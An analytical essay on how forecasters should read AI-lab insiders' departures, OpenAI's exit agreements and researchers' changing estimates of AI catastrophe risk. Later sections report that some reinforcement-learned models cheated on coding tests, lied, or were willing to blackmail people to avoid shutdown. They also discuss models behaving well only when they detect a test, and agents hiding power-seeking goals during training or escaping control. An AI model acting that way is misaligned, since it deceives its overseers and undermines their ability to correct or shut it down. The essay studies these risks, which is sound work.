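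Conservation of expected evidence applies here too, so a year without resignations should lower the optimistic outsider's estimate from 16% to about 15%, though few people report becoming less worried because a safety team stayed together.

#### Private information and delay

Leike knew from daily experience that his team was struggling for computing power. To Kokotajlo, OpenAI's safety procedures, including a joint board with Microsoft that reviewed new models, rarely seemed to slow anything down. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". Kokotajlo said Altman appeared to agree, but little changed. These details come from a June 2024 New York Times report that the NZ Herald also carried.

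Outsiders learned late about what insiders had seen. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had begun thinking about leaving before the board fight of November 2023, and that the removal of three safety-minded directors "sort of sealed the deal". He resigned in April 2024, and the public heard his reasons in May. A forecaster who raised a risk estimate that May because OpenAI seemed to be getting worse was partly reacting to things insiders had seen in 2023.

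Private information can also be reassuring. An employee might know that managers had delayed a release over a safety problem, or that an alarming rumour was false, and confidentiality rules would keep that from the public too. Insiders should therefore revise their estimates of the risk more than outsiders do, whether up or down, although people who hear mainly from employees who quit will get mostly bad news.

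#### People who expected better

Safety researchers who chose to work at OpenAI presumably had a higher opinion of it than equally worried people who stayed away, so they could be disappointed more. Saunders said that he "did not sign up for" an attitude of putting things out into the world and fixing them later. In the example, hearing the full story moves the optimistic outsider by 6 points and the cynical one by only about 2, and many safety staff had probably joined with a view like the optimist's.

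In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models. Kokotajlo said he was disappointed but not surprised. He said the plan in 2022 had been to test models for long-term risks, get companies to commit to responses, and use the results as a template for legislation, and he called OpenAI's opposition a betrayal of that plan. It would have surprised him in 2022, but by 2024 he had already lost confidence in the company.

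#### Who stays, who leaves and who speaks

The people who remain at a lab are not a random sample of those who have seen inside it. When the board removed Altman, the vast majority of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless he returned, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, which noted that their equity would be worth millions of dollars if the company did well commercially. Kokotajlo warned of the same pressure, saying that staff at each company tend to conclude that it would be good for humanity if their company won the race, because "that's the conclusion that is incentivized".

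The people who left are a selected group too. OpenAI hired people to study extreme risks, and such people tend to think catastrophe is relatively likely already, so their alarm on leaving partly reflects what many of them believed when they joined. Goldman mentions several prominent sceptics, including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who thought AGI was decades away and the threat to humanity overhyped. On their view, the departures show that a worried minority and the company parted ways, which is little evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

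People who stay at an AI lab do not always approve of it. Shlegeris usually advises worried people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, since even ten thoughtful employees could substantially reduce the danger there. So some of the most worried people may stay because of the same concerns that lead others to leave. About half of the 30 people Kokotajlo counted were still at OpenAI in August 2024, but we can infer little from that about their views of the company.

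### How OpenAI's exit terms hid evidence

For the optimistic outsider, the difference between a silent resignation and an explained one is 4 points, and OpenAI's standard exit agreement made silence more likely. It barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from revealing that the agreement existed. Staff who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong post, estimates that over 500 people may have signed. Some had since taken jobs in which they might have to judge OpenAI, including senior roles at the British and American AI safety institutes.

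Keeping the ban on criticism secret did more damage to the evidence than the ban itself. If outsiders had known about the ban, they could have ignored the silence of anyone covered by it. Because they didn't know, they could easily mistake silence for contentment. In the example, an outsider who assumed that anyone leaving after a refusal would mention it should have taken a silent resignation as evidence that there had been no refusal, and lowered their estimate from 16% to about 13%. On learning that a contract could explain the silence, the same outsider should raise the estimate to 18%, an increase of about 5 points without any news about a model, a test or a safety policy.

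Saunders's case shows how little information outsiders had. He announced on a forum that he had resigned, and when a reader asked why he was posting about it, he replied, "No comment." Readers could only guess that an agreement prevented him from saying more.

Kokotajlo refused to sign and was prepared to lose about $1.7 million in equity, the vast majority of his net worth. OpenAI eventually let him keep it, but he could not have counted on that. His willingness to lose the money is strong evidence that he meant what he said about OpenAI, though not that he was right.

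On 23 May 2024, less than a week after the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms, OpenAI began to release former employees from the ban on criticising it and apologised to them. It made an exception where it had also promised not to criticise the employee, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). One early employee still hesitated to say he was free, because he was apparently forbidden to mention that the agreement had existed and had to write to the company for permission.

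Beth Barnes, the head of METR, had signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement but doubted that it was the main obstacle to criticism. She said in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that she had assumed it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and that the threat to her finances had never affected her decisions. She thought three other pressures mattered more: ordinary confidentiality rules, the labs' power to make life harder for critics and their colleagues, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts instead of campaigners. These pressures remained after OpenAI dropped its ban and also exist at other labs, so outsiders should still not take a former employee's silence as approval.

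The terms were also evidence about OpenAI's leaders. Altman said he had not known about the threat to equity, but documents leaked to Vox a few days later carried his signature and those of other senior executives, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. The signatures give outsiders some support for the distrust that Ngo and Kokotajlo expressed, without relying on anyone's private experience. They don't prove that Altman lied, because a chief executive may sign papers without reading them closely.

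#### The 2024 letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI. Six signed anonymously, and four of those were still employed there. They wrote that labs had extensive private information about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how large the risks were, but only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with the public. They asked the companies for four things:

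- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no financial punishment for it
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- a culture of open criticism, with protection for trade secrets
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and already gave employees ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. Those channels would not have fully met the second request, because the signatories wanted one that also reached regulators and independent experts.

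The letter shows that at least four people then working at OpenAI supported the complaint but were unwilling to give their names. It contains no new fact about any model, so it is not a leak. The signatories agreed that the public was missing evidence, even though their estimates of the probability of catastrophe varied a good deal. Nanda, who signed while working at Google DeepMind, had given Carlsmith's six premises probabilities that multiplied to only 9%, far below Kokotajlo's figures.

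### Three people whose views left a record

If inside information had revealed a much greater danger, people who worked at OpenAI should have sharply raised their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. None of the seven who left seems to have published two estimates for exactly the same outcome and date, but Kokotajlo came close.

#### Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo gave his first estimate in his review of Carlsmith's report, before he joined OpenAI. The New York Times reported his second estimate two months after he resigned.

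| | 2021 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 65% | 70% |
| Outcome | Existential catastrophe from AI that seeks power | Advanced AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity |
| Date | By 2070 | None given |

The later wording could include a disaster that humanity survives, and it has no deadline. Both differences would tend to raise the number, so his estimate for the original question might not have risen at all. He had also come to expect AGI much sooner, with a 50% chance by 2027, so even a real rise of 5 points might have had nothing to do with OpenAI's conduct.

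He had formed most of his 70% estimate before he joined OpenAI, but many readers saw the figure in an article about whistle-blowers and could easily have thought it reflected what he saw there. Readers who became more worried because an insider gave 70% should have based that added worry on his long-standing arguments, which were available in 2021, and only slightly on his experience at OpenAI.

He could have lost faith in the company and still changed his estimate this little. To use invented numbers, suppose that when he joined, he thought there was a 50% chance that OpenAI would behave responsibly, and put the risk of catastrophe at 60% if it did and 70% if it did not. His overall estimate would have been 65%, and losing all hope of responsible behavior would have raised it only to 70%.

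#### Leike

Leike's view moved further, although he expressed it in words rather than numbers. When he and Sutskever announced Superalignment in July 2023, they said they were optimistic that a focused effort could succeed. Ten months later, Leike wrote that he was "concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there", in posts that *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* quotes at length. He made both statements at the time, so hindsight bias can't explain the change.

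The first was a company announcement meant partly to attract recruits, so it may overstate how hopeful he was. Still, the reasons he gave for his later concern were about the company's conduct, and he did not say that the research had turned out to be impossible.

He also joined Anthropic within weeks to continue similar research. An outsider who counts his departure as bad news about OpenAI should count that choice as mildly good news about Anthropic. The two partly offset each other in an estimate of the world's overall risk, because the work continued at a lab he trusted more.

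#### Carlsmith

Carlsmith, by contrast, wrote about catastrophic risk for years as an outsider before joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* he gave a double-digit probability that AI would destroy humanity's entire future. He thought Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing the catastrophe or playing an important part in it, and that a wiser world would not allow any company to build superintelligence.

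He joined because he thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance and that he could be especially useful there. A frontier lab can publish evidence of danger, set an example for its industry and support regulation, and he thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things. But he was wary of any plan that relied on Anthropic doing them at great commercial cost. One reader thought the essay made a complete case against taking the job.

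His public estimate had hardly changed. He had given more than 10% by May 2022 and "double-digit" in 2025, which could mean the same or much more. Nearly all the disputed conduct happened between those two statements. He did say he had become more pessimistic, but the reason he gave was that he had spent much of the year working out the best available plan for making advanced AI safe, and it was nowhere near good enough.

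Carlsmith warned readers not to take his move to Anthropic as approval of everything the company did. He acknowledged that it was some evidence of his view of the company, because he would have felt less comfortable at some of its competitors. He criticised the secret non-disparagement agreements that Anthropic once used and has since abandoned. He also saw a risk that the opinions of the people around him or his financial interest in the company would distort his judgment. To guard against this, he planned to keep in touch with people who held a range of views and to make sure he could comfortably afford to leave. Before starting, he secured the right to publish without approval on anything except his work there.

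A career move mostly shows where someone thinks they can be useful, and only indirectly how dangerous they think AI is. Outsiders had read resignations as a sign of alarm, which would imply that new hires are unworried. But Carlsmith, a new hire, was plainly more worried than most people who have never considered working at a lab.

### Employees who spoke from inside in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Two years earlier, thirteen people had signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, nearly half of them anonymously.

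The larger letter's signatories had not resigned, so it corrects for some of the selection in the 2024 evidence and makes it harder to argue that worried people had all left and that those who stayed saw no problem. But signing was probably less risky than it had been in 2024. The signatories asked for government action instead of accusing their employers, and several of those employers' chief executives backed a slowdown within two months. The letter is good evidence that concern was widespread inside the labs, but weak evidence about how carefully any particular lab was behaving.

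Lab employees could still lose their jobs after speaking to outsiders, although the reason for one set of dismissals is disputed. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers rejected this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

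Outsiders can't settle that dispute without seeing the messages, but they can still treat the dismissal as evidence about whether the lab is racing. Suppose that in a given year any lab has a 3% chance of dismissing safety staff for a real breach, and that the chance of using a breach as a pretext is 6% at a racing lab and 1% at a careful one. A disputed dismissal is then 9% likely at a racing lab and 4% likely at a careful one, or a little over twice as likely if the lab is racing. Knowing that the researchers' account was true would justify a much larger update toward thinking the lab is racing, while knowing that OpenAI's was true would justify hardly any.

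The three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, outsiders will hear fewer complaints from the remaining staff however the company behaves, and will again have to be careful not to mistake silence for contentment. Outside evaluators such as METR could also learn less, because they get some of their information from talking to those staff.

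## Separating the technical and institutional parts of an estimate

The cynic and the optimist in the worked example agreed about how dangerous racing was and disagreed only about how likely it was. Real forecasters can disagree about both, and a single catastrophe estimate doesn't show which. The disagreement becomes visible when they write the estimate as a sum over levels of care:

P(catastrophe) = P(level 1) × P(catastrophe | level 1) + P(level 2) × P(catastrophe | level 2) + …

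A level of care is how cautiously labs and governments behave while they build very powerful AI. The levels must cover every possibility without overlapping, so that their probabilities add up to 100%. Strong institutional pessimism means giving high probabilities to the careless levels. Technical pessimism shows up mostly as a higher risk of catastrophe at each level, and most clearly at the most careful one.

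### Five plans and four kinds of developer

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) described five plans that differ in political will and therefore in how much time safety researchers get.

| Plan | Who acts | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years, while AI improves slowly under control |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years of lead over rivals |
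| C | The leading AI company | A lead of 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Both figures reflect his view of how hard alignment is, so the tenfold difference comes from what people do about it. He thought most effort should go into improving the chances of Plans C and D, where the leaders and staff of AI companies have the most influence.

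Nine months earlier, in *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris had used a coarser scale with four situations. In the first, careful developers aim to keep the chance that their AI systems escape in the first year of use below 1%, and below 5% even if a model tries hard to get around the safeguards. In the second, a reasonable developer is in a great hurry. In the third, an unreasonable developer is bad at safety and makes little effort. In the fourth, a developer is fighting an existential war and considers an AI takeover no worse than defeat.

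Shlegeris didn't estimate the risk in each situation, so the scale can't be used to calculate a total risk. Any list of levels also has the problem that different labs may be at different levels at once. Shlegeris thought that if many companies deploy powerful AI at the same time, at least some would very likely be careless about misalignment. Each level in the formula therefore has to describe the whole world rather than a single lab.

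### How one number hides two changes

Suppose a forecaster uses only two levels, a careful one with Greenblatt's 7% risk and a careless one with his 75%, and at first thinks them equally likely. (The probabilities of the levels are invented.) Labs then behave badly, and the forecaster raises the chance of the careless level to 70%. Later, researchers make progress on alignment, and the two risks fall to 5% and 50%.

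| | Chance of careless level | Risk if careful | Risk if careless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 7% | 75% | 41% |
| After bad conduct | 70% | 7% | 75% | 54.6% |
| After technical progress | 70% | 5% | 50% | 36.5% |

The final estimate is lower than the first, although the forecaster now has much less faith in institutions. Readers who saw only the 41% and the 36.5% would probably conclude that the labs' conduct hadn't worried the forecaster.

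The number of points the bad conduct added depends on the order of events. In the table, it added 13.6 points. If the technical progress had come first, the total would have fallen to 27.5%, and the same bad conduct would then have added only 9 points, because carelessness does less damage when the technology is safer.

Two people can also reach the same total in very different ways. A second forecaster might think institutions are 90% likely to be careless, and put the risk at 45% if they are and 5% if they aren't, which also gives 41%. If both forecasters become certain that institutions will be careless, the first should go up to 75% and the second only to 45%. Only the second could fairly say that their original estimate already mostly accounted for bad conduct.

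### The estimates behind *AI 2040*

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit led by Kokotajlo, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The project called this proposal Plan A and stressed in *AI 2040* that it was a recommendation, not a prediction. Greenblatt was one of the six authors. Their estimates are the closest thing to a published version of the formula with values filled in.

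*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports these numbers from a supplement by Lifland. The risk estimates below are Lifland's own and assume that someone attempts each plan starting in early 2029. The last column shows the range across five of the authors.

| Plan | What happens | Risk of misaligned takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify | 28% | 3–15% |
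| B | The US sabotages China's AI projects and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US buys time with domestic regulation | 55% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading lab spends part of its lead on safety | 60% | 10–20% |
| D | Labs race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources going to safety | 75% | 25–50% |

Lifland said he was "very much not confident" in the precise figures but was confident that Plan A was much better than Plans B to D. All five authors thought Plan D was the most likely.

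Lab conduct is most relevant to the choice between Plans C and D, because a leading lab can decide by itself to use some of its lead for safety. On Lifland's figures, that choice changes the risk by 15 percentage points, while the choice between Plans A and D, which is mainly up to governments, changes it by 47. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from C to D would raise the total risk by 1.5 points, and moving them from A to D would raise it by 4.7. Someone with these estimates should react more to news that rules out an international agreement than to equally strong news that a lab has become careless.

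Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and the lead author, Thomas Larsen, disagreed about the risk of takeover under the version of Plan C in their scenario. Greenblatt put it at about 20%, and the other two put it at roughly 70%. All three were judging the same story about what companies and governments did, so different expectations of the labs can't account for much of the 50-point gap. Most of it must come from technical disagreements.

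Kokotajlo and Greenblatt also thought it similarly likely that the race would continue, giving Plan D a 30% and a 28% chance respectively. But Kokotajlo thought Plan D had a 90% chance of leading to takeover, while Greenblatt thought it had a 45% chance. Plan D therefore contributes 27 percentage points to Kokotajlo's overall risk estimate and about 13 to Greenblatt's. Greenblatt's total would rise by only about 1 point if he adopted Kokotajlo's probability of Plan D, but by about 13 if he adopted Kokotajlo's probability of takeover under it.

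These numbers depend on how the authors define each plan. 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, gives a 5–20% chance of Plan A "or something like it", a little higher than in Lifland's supplement, perhaps because the wording is looser. The authors' individual estimates of takeover risk under Plan A range from 19% to 30%, compared with Greenblatt's 7% for the plan he called Plan A in 2025. But the two plans differ in detail, and the later estimates allow for clumsy attempts as well as good ones. A forecaster who combined the takeover risks from one publication with the odds of each plan from the other would get a meaningless total.

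### Why the two parts overlap

The formula can't cleanly separate the two kinds of pessimism, because how much institutional conduct matters depends on how hard alignment is. Conduct has little effect on the estimate of someone who thinks alignment is nearly automatic, or nearly impossible, like the pessimist in the earlier example. It has the most effect between those extremes, as these invented figures show.

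| Difficulty of alignment | Risk if institutions are careful | Risk if they are careless | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly automatic | 1% | 3% | 2 points |
| In between | 15% | 70% | 55 points |
| Nearly impossible | 95% | 99% | 4 points |

Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% to these three possibilities. The overall risk is then about 36% with careful institutions and 65% with careless ones. Nearly all of that 29-point difference comes from the middle row.

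Good technical news can therefore make labs' conduct matter more. If research convinces the forecaster that alignment is probably not hopeless, they might move 20 points of probability from the bottom row to the middle one. The risk falls to about 20% with careful institutions but only to about 60% with careless ones, so the difference grows to 39 points. The research gives little reassurance to a forecaster who is sure that labs will be careless.

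#### Research that careless labs do not do

The risk at a given level also depends on how much safety research people do there, which is partly an institutional matter. In Hamamoto's account of *AI 2040*, Plan A includes a million researcher-years of safety work, compared with 200 under Plan D, and 200,000 times as much computing power for safety. *AI 2040*'s high risk estimate for Plan D is based partly on a judgment about alignment and partly on one about what so few people could do in about a year.

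Shlegeris imagined a similar shortage inside a single careless company, where ten worried employees might get 3% of its computing power. One commenter thought they would probably get about a tenth of that.

Neglect can also raise the risk at the careful level. If labs do little safety research for several years before governments agree to slow down, researchers will start the slowdown knowing less than they could have. News of neglect should therefore raise our estimate of how likely the careless levels are and, slightly, our estimate of the risk even if institutions later become careful.

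Technical findings can also change institutions. Shlegeris suggested that the ten employees should gather concrete evidence of danger to increase political will. Suppose such evidence raises the two risks in the earlier example from 7% to 10% and from 75% to 80%, but frightens governments enough to cut the chance of carelessness from 70% to 60%. The total risk falls from 54.6% to 52%, even though the forecaster now thinks the technology is more dangerous.

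#### Hard enough for the time available

"Hard" usually means hard to do in the time available, and institutions largely decide how much time that is. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gave a 95% chance that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that someone might still deploy. His estimate depended on the time available as well as technical difficulty. He wrote that he expected a problem too hard to solve between when the first team built a sufficiently capable system and when someone deployed one, but not a problem of "herculean difficulty". He expected that period to be short because he thought civilisation incapable of the coordination needed to extend it, and AI researchers unlikely to become much more competent about alignment.

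Soares's 95% therefore already includes a good deal of institutional pessimism. If he had become convinced that the world would spend twenty years on the last step, the number should have fallen, even with no advance in research. Carlsmith expected more time by default because he thought bureaucracy, regulation and fear of new technology would delay large-scale use, not because he trusted everyone to be responsible. He also thought researchers would have years to study systems similar enough to the dangerous ones.

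Kokotajlo's position in July 2026 had the same structure. He thought alignment was probably solvable if the world carried out Plan A really well, but overall he expected that people would not solve it in time. He doubted that human researchers alone could do it even in a decade, and hoped for a large workforce of trustworthy AI researchers that think much faster than people. He also thought that making AI safe would take extra time, money and computing power, just as seat belts add to the price of a car. If so, a lab moving at maximum speed can't succeed, however good its methods are. It would therefore be misleading to call Kokotajlo either a technical or an institutional pessimist.

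Forecasters can reduce the overlap by stating how much time and effort a technical estimate assumes. Readers can compare "a 28% risk with a verified slowdown from 2029" with "a 75% risk if labs race", but they can't compare either with "alignment is hard".

### A survey that asked about causes

An early survey of why people worried about AI shows how difficult it is to separate the technical and institutional parts. In May 2021, Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied (*“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, 2021). Those asked included researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Bensinger worked, and several other organisations.

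Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be worth drastically less than it could have been. They differed in the cause:

| Cause | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity does not do enough technical AI safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended | 30% | about 40% |

To make the first cause concrete, Bensinger suggested imagining that ten thousand top researchers had the equivalent of 200 years to work on safety before anyone built AGI. The first question was roughly how much worse the real future would be than the imagined one. He included the second question because some people might expect misaligned AI to cause disaster even after such an effort.

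The small gap between the averages suggests that respondents were mostly worried about a problem they thought research could greatly reduce. If many had considered alignment impossible, the second average should have been much higher than the first. This inference is loose because some respondents gave a higher answer to the first question than to the second. One explained that technical research might also prevent AI dangers other than misalignment.

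Respondents might expect research to fall short because alignment is very hard, or because labs and governments put too little into it. Either belief would raise the answer to the first question, so the survey can't separate them. One respondent, who answered 25% and 30%, pointed out that a civilisation's willingness to pause for so much research would itself remove most of the risk. This respondent valued the imaginary researchers partly as a sign of good institutions.

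The gap between a person's two answers doesn't isolate their view of institutions either. One respondent, who answered 26% and 66%, explained the difference by saying that the builders of powerful AI might apply a solution badly or not at all, that competition might put anyone who accepted a less capable but safer system at a disadvantage, or that alignment might be impossible. The first reason is institutional, the second is mixed, and the third is technical, but the 40-point gap combines all three. Another respondent, who answered 68% and 63%, counted failures to apply the research under the first question. So the same lab's carelessness could raise one person's first answer and another person's second.

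The numbers also cover a wider range of outcomes than a catastrophe estimate does. One respondent noted that a wonderful future could still be drastically worse than the best possible one, and said they would have given a lower number for an outright disaster. Bensinger also advised caution because fewer than four in ten people had replied, those who did may have held different views from those who didn't, and many respondents said their answers were unstable.

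The comments show what people expected from labs before 2023 better than the averages do. The respondent who answered 10% and 12% explained that the second number was slightly higher because the people who build AGI might ignore what the research tells them to do. The most pessimistic respondent, who answered 98% and 96%, thought there was a large chance that the people deploying AI wouldn't care. That respondent had counted the resulting disasters as unintended, and said that leaving them out would reduce the second answer to about 85%. About 11 points of the estimate therefore came from careless deployment, a risk that few other records from the period quantify.

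## Whether technical pessimism fell, held steady or was added to

A researcher who trusts the labs less in 2026 than in 2022 may now think alignment is easier than it seemed in 2022, harder, or about as hard. We can't tell which from the researcher's overall estimate of catastrophic risk, but the separate estimates behind it should change differently in each case.

| What changed | Risk if developers are careful | Chance that developers are careless | Overall estimate |
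|---|---|---|---|
| Technical pessimism fell | Lower | Same | Lower |
| Neither kind of pessimism changed | Same | Same | Same |
| Technical pessimism held steady and institutional pessimism grew | Same | Higher | Higher |
| Technical pessimism fell and institutional pessimism grew | Lower | Higher | Could go either way |
| Dangerous AI came to seem closer | Same | Same | Higher for early dates, similar for late ones |

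The best evidence of whether technical pessimism changed is what the same person said about it on two or more dates, with reasons. Few people have left such a record, and most of them expressed their views in words rather than numbers.

### Researchers who grew more hopeful

In 2023 Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20% if labs deployed transformative AI within ten years and followed a safety plan he had outlined in a talk. He called that risk totally unacceptable, but admitted that it had felt low to him because his estimate of existential risk from AI used to be "way higher". He was also becoming more hopeful that labs would take much more care than the plan assumed. By January 2025, in *Ten people on the inside*, he thought it pretty likely that if powerful AI came soon, safety would depend on a handful of worried employees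 at a company that professed concern about the danger but didn't act on it.

Shlegeris's estimate had therefore fallen before most of the disputed conduct, while his hopes for the labs rose and then sank. He didn't say how much of the early fall came from the technical problem looking easier, so the record shows his change of mind about institutions more clearly than any change about the technical problem.

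Jan Leike, who moved from OpenAI's Superalignment team to Anthropic, has left a fuller record.

| Date | His view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Optimistic about alignment | Not recorded here |
| 2023 | His approach was "pretty likely going to work" | Checking research is easier than producing it, so AI can do much of the work |
| May 2024 | Concerned about OpenAI's direction | The company's priorities |
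| Early 2025 | "Pretty nervous" | New models cheated and deceived |
| January 2026 | More optimistic than ever before | Simple fixes had made models behave much better |

The 2023 remark comes from an interview with 80,000 Hours, and the 2024 view comes from the posts he wrote when he left OpenAI. The other three come from his 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*. He lost confidence first in his employer and then in the models.

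The second loss came after labs began relying much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Some of the early models trained this way cheated on programming tests or lied often, and most were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike wrote a worried memo to his colleagues at Anthropic, but he later said it "didn't age well".

He changed his mind mainly because of automated audits, in which one AI model tries to make another misbehave by putting it in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people, and a third model grades the result. Anthropic's models improved markedly on this measure between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. After Anthropic added some training material aimed at behaviour such as blackmail, the rate of that behaviour in its models fell to essentially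 zero.

A model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Leike took this possibility seriously but thought it explained little of the improvement. When Anthropic removed training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, the model became less suspicious and behaved better. If it had been behaving well only because it suspected a test, its behaviour should have got worse. He could not vouch for other companies' models.

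His technical pessimism had clearly fallen since early 2025. The drop since 2023 was smaller, because he was already hopeful then. He also calls aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem because existing methods rely on people understanding what the models do, as he and Sutskever had admitted in 2023. His team spent much of 2025 on tasks whose answers are hard to grade, and made little progress.

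He still hopes, as he did at OpenAI, to hand that problem to a trustworthy AI that is as good at alignment research as people are. People could check its work because it is in their own field. If people could eventually find a way to align superintelligence, such an AI could too.

One reader of the essay raised the serious objection that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, while thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. The copies would also make more small judgments than anyone could check, such as which results to plot or follow up.

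#### When ideas are not the bottleneck

Rohin Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, already had little technical pessimism in 2021, when his estimate using Carlsmith's premises was about 4%. In December 2025 he told 80,000 Hours podcast host Wiblin that catastrophic misalignment was plausible but that he knew of no argument strong enough to make him expect it by default.

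One of his reasons was that labs train models on tasks lasting a week at most. He expected this to teach a model to grab short-term rewards, not to pursue an ambitious goal for years. He also looked into the well-known experiments in which models lied or schemed, and thought most of them showed something else. In some of Anthropic's experiments, for instance, a model resisted attempts to change its values, which was arguably what its training had taught it to do.

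Shah's view of what holds back safety work had changed more. He said his team mostly knew what it needed to do, and that over the past year or two it had increasingly needed people who could get obvious improvements into Gemini, Google's main model. Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, from speed to the number of languages it handles, and a change that makes it safer may unexpectedly damage something else, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time.

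This is a mild form of institutional pessimism, although Shah does not think the company is acting in bad faith. He advises outsiders to treat AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile, and to show them exactly what to do and why it won't harm the product. If AI greatly speeds up research, he expects safety research to roughly keep pace, but he is less confident that governance will keep up.

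One of Shah's examples is a reason to be careful with the claim that researchers know what to do. Two or three years earlier, many people wanted to include more writing about alignment in training data so that models would be better at helping with alignment research. Most now want to filter it out, partly because a misaligned model could use it to learn how people planned to catch it. Shah used this example to argue against binding commitments, but it also shows that an obvious improvement can become a mistake within three years.

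### Researchers who still expected the hard part

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The title, which the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) calls self-explanatory, covers careful labs too, so the book's conclusion depends little on lab conduct. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and so can't choose what a system will want. Soares had put the chance of catastrophe at 77% or more in 2021, and Yudkowsky had been close to certain in 2022. Their technical pessimism held steady, and it was already so high that only good technical news could have changed it much.

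Evan Hubinger is a more informative case because he accepts most of the good news. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025 and adapted from a document for his colleagues at Anthropic, he describes most current models as "pretty well aligned". He also revisits three ways that training might produce misaligned AI, which he had listed in a talk in early 2024 along with a probability that each would be a catastrophic problem.

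| Possible cause | Early 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough to produce a misaligned model | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | No new figure, only easily detected cases so far |
| Training on long tasks in the real world produces a power-seeking agent | 20–25% | No new figure, still his main concern |

If the three problems are independent and the two missing figures did not change, the chance that at least one would prove catastrophic was about 37% in 2024 and 34% in 2025, using the middle of each range. His technical pessimism therefore fell slightly, but the good news mostly concerned the danger he had already considered least likely.

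He thinks the character problem will get harder as models improve. A model can imitate many kinds of character, and he thinks today's misbehaving models often imitate fictional AI villains, who are easy to spot. A more capable model may do better in training by acting as it predicts a real superintelligence would. If that character were misaligned, it could hide its aims far better.

Hubinger's main concern has barely been tested. Suppose a company trains a model to run a business over a long period. Money, influence and staying in operation all help with that task, so the training rewards the model for pursuing them. If the model develops goals of its own, it has a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changes those goals, and training that only rewards results then has no bad behaviour to correct. Hubinger thought labs had done little training of this kind by late 2025 but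 were clearly moving towards it.

Whether today's well-behaved models should reassure anyone depends on what the pessimists had predicted. Some early arguments implied that any very capable AI would follow instructions so literally that the results would be disastrous, but models have turned out to be much more sensible. The researcher Alex Turner made this point when he rejected the usual takeover story in an interview for *Big Picture AI Safety*, a study of expert opinion published by the research organisation FAR AI. People who relied on those arguments should have become less worried. But if the danger comes from AI that is too capable for people to check, both optimists and pessimists would have expected good behaviour at this stage, so it is little evidence for either view.

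Hubinger also supports Leike's plan to hand alignment research to AI, but thinks people still need to work on the hard parts. They would first have to align the AI that does the research, which might require solving some of those parts and might take longer than a lab in a race would allow. Leike and Hubinger work at the same company and agree about how its models behave, so they disagree mostly about what can be predicted from that behaviour.

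#### Greenblatt's experience with the same models

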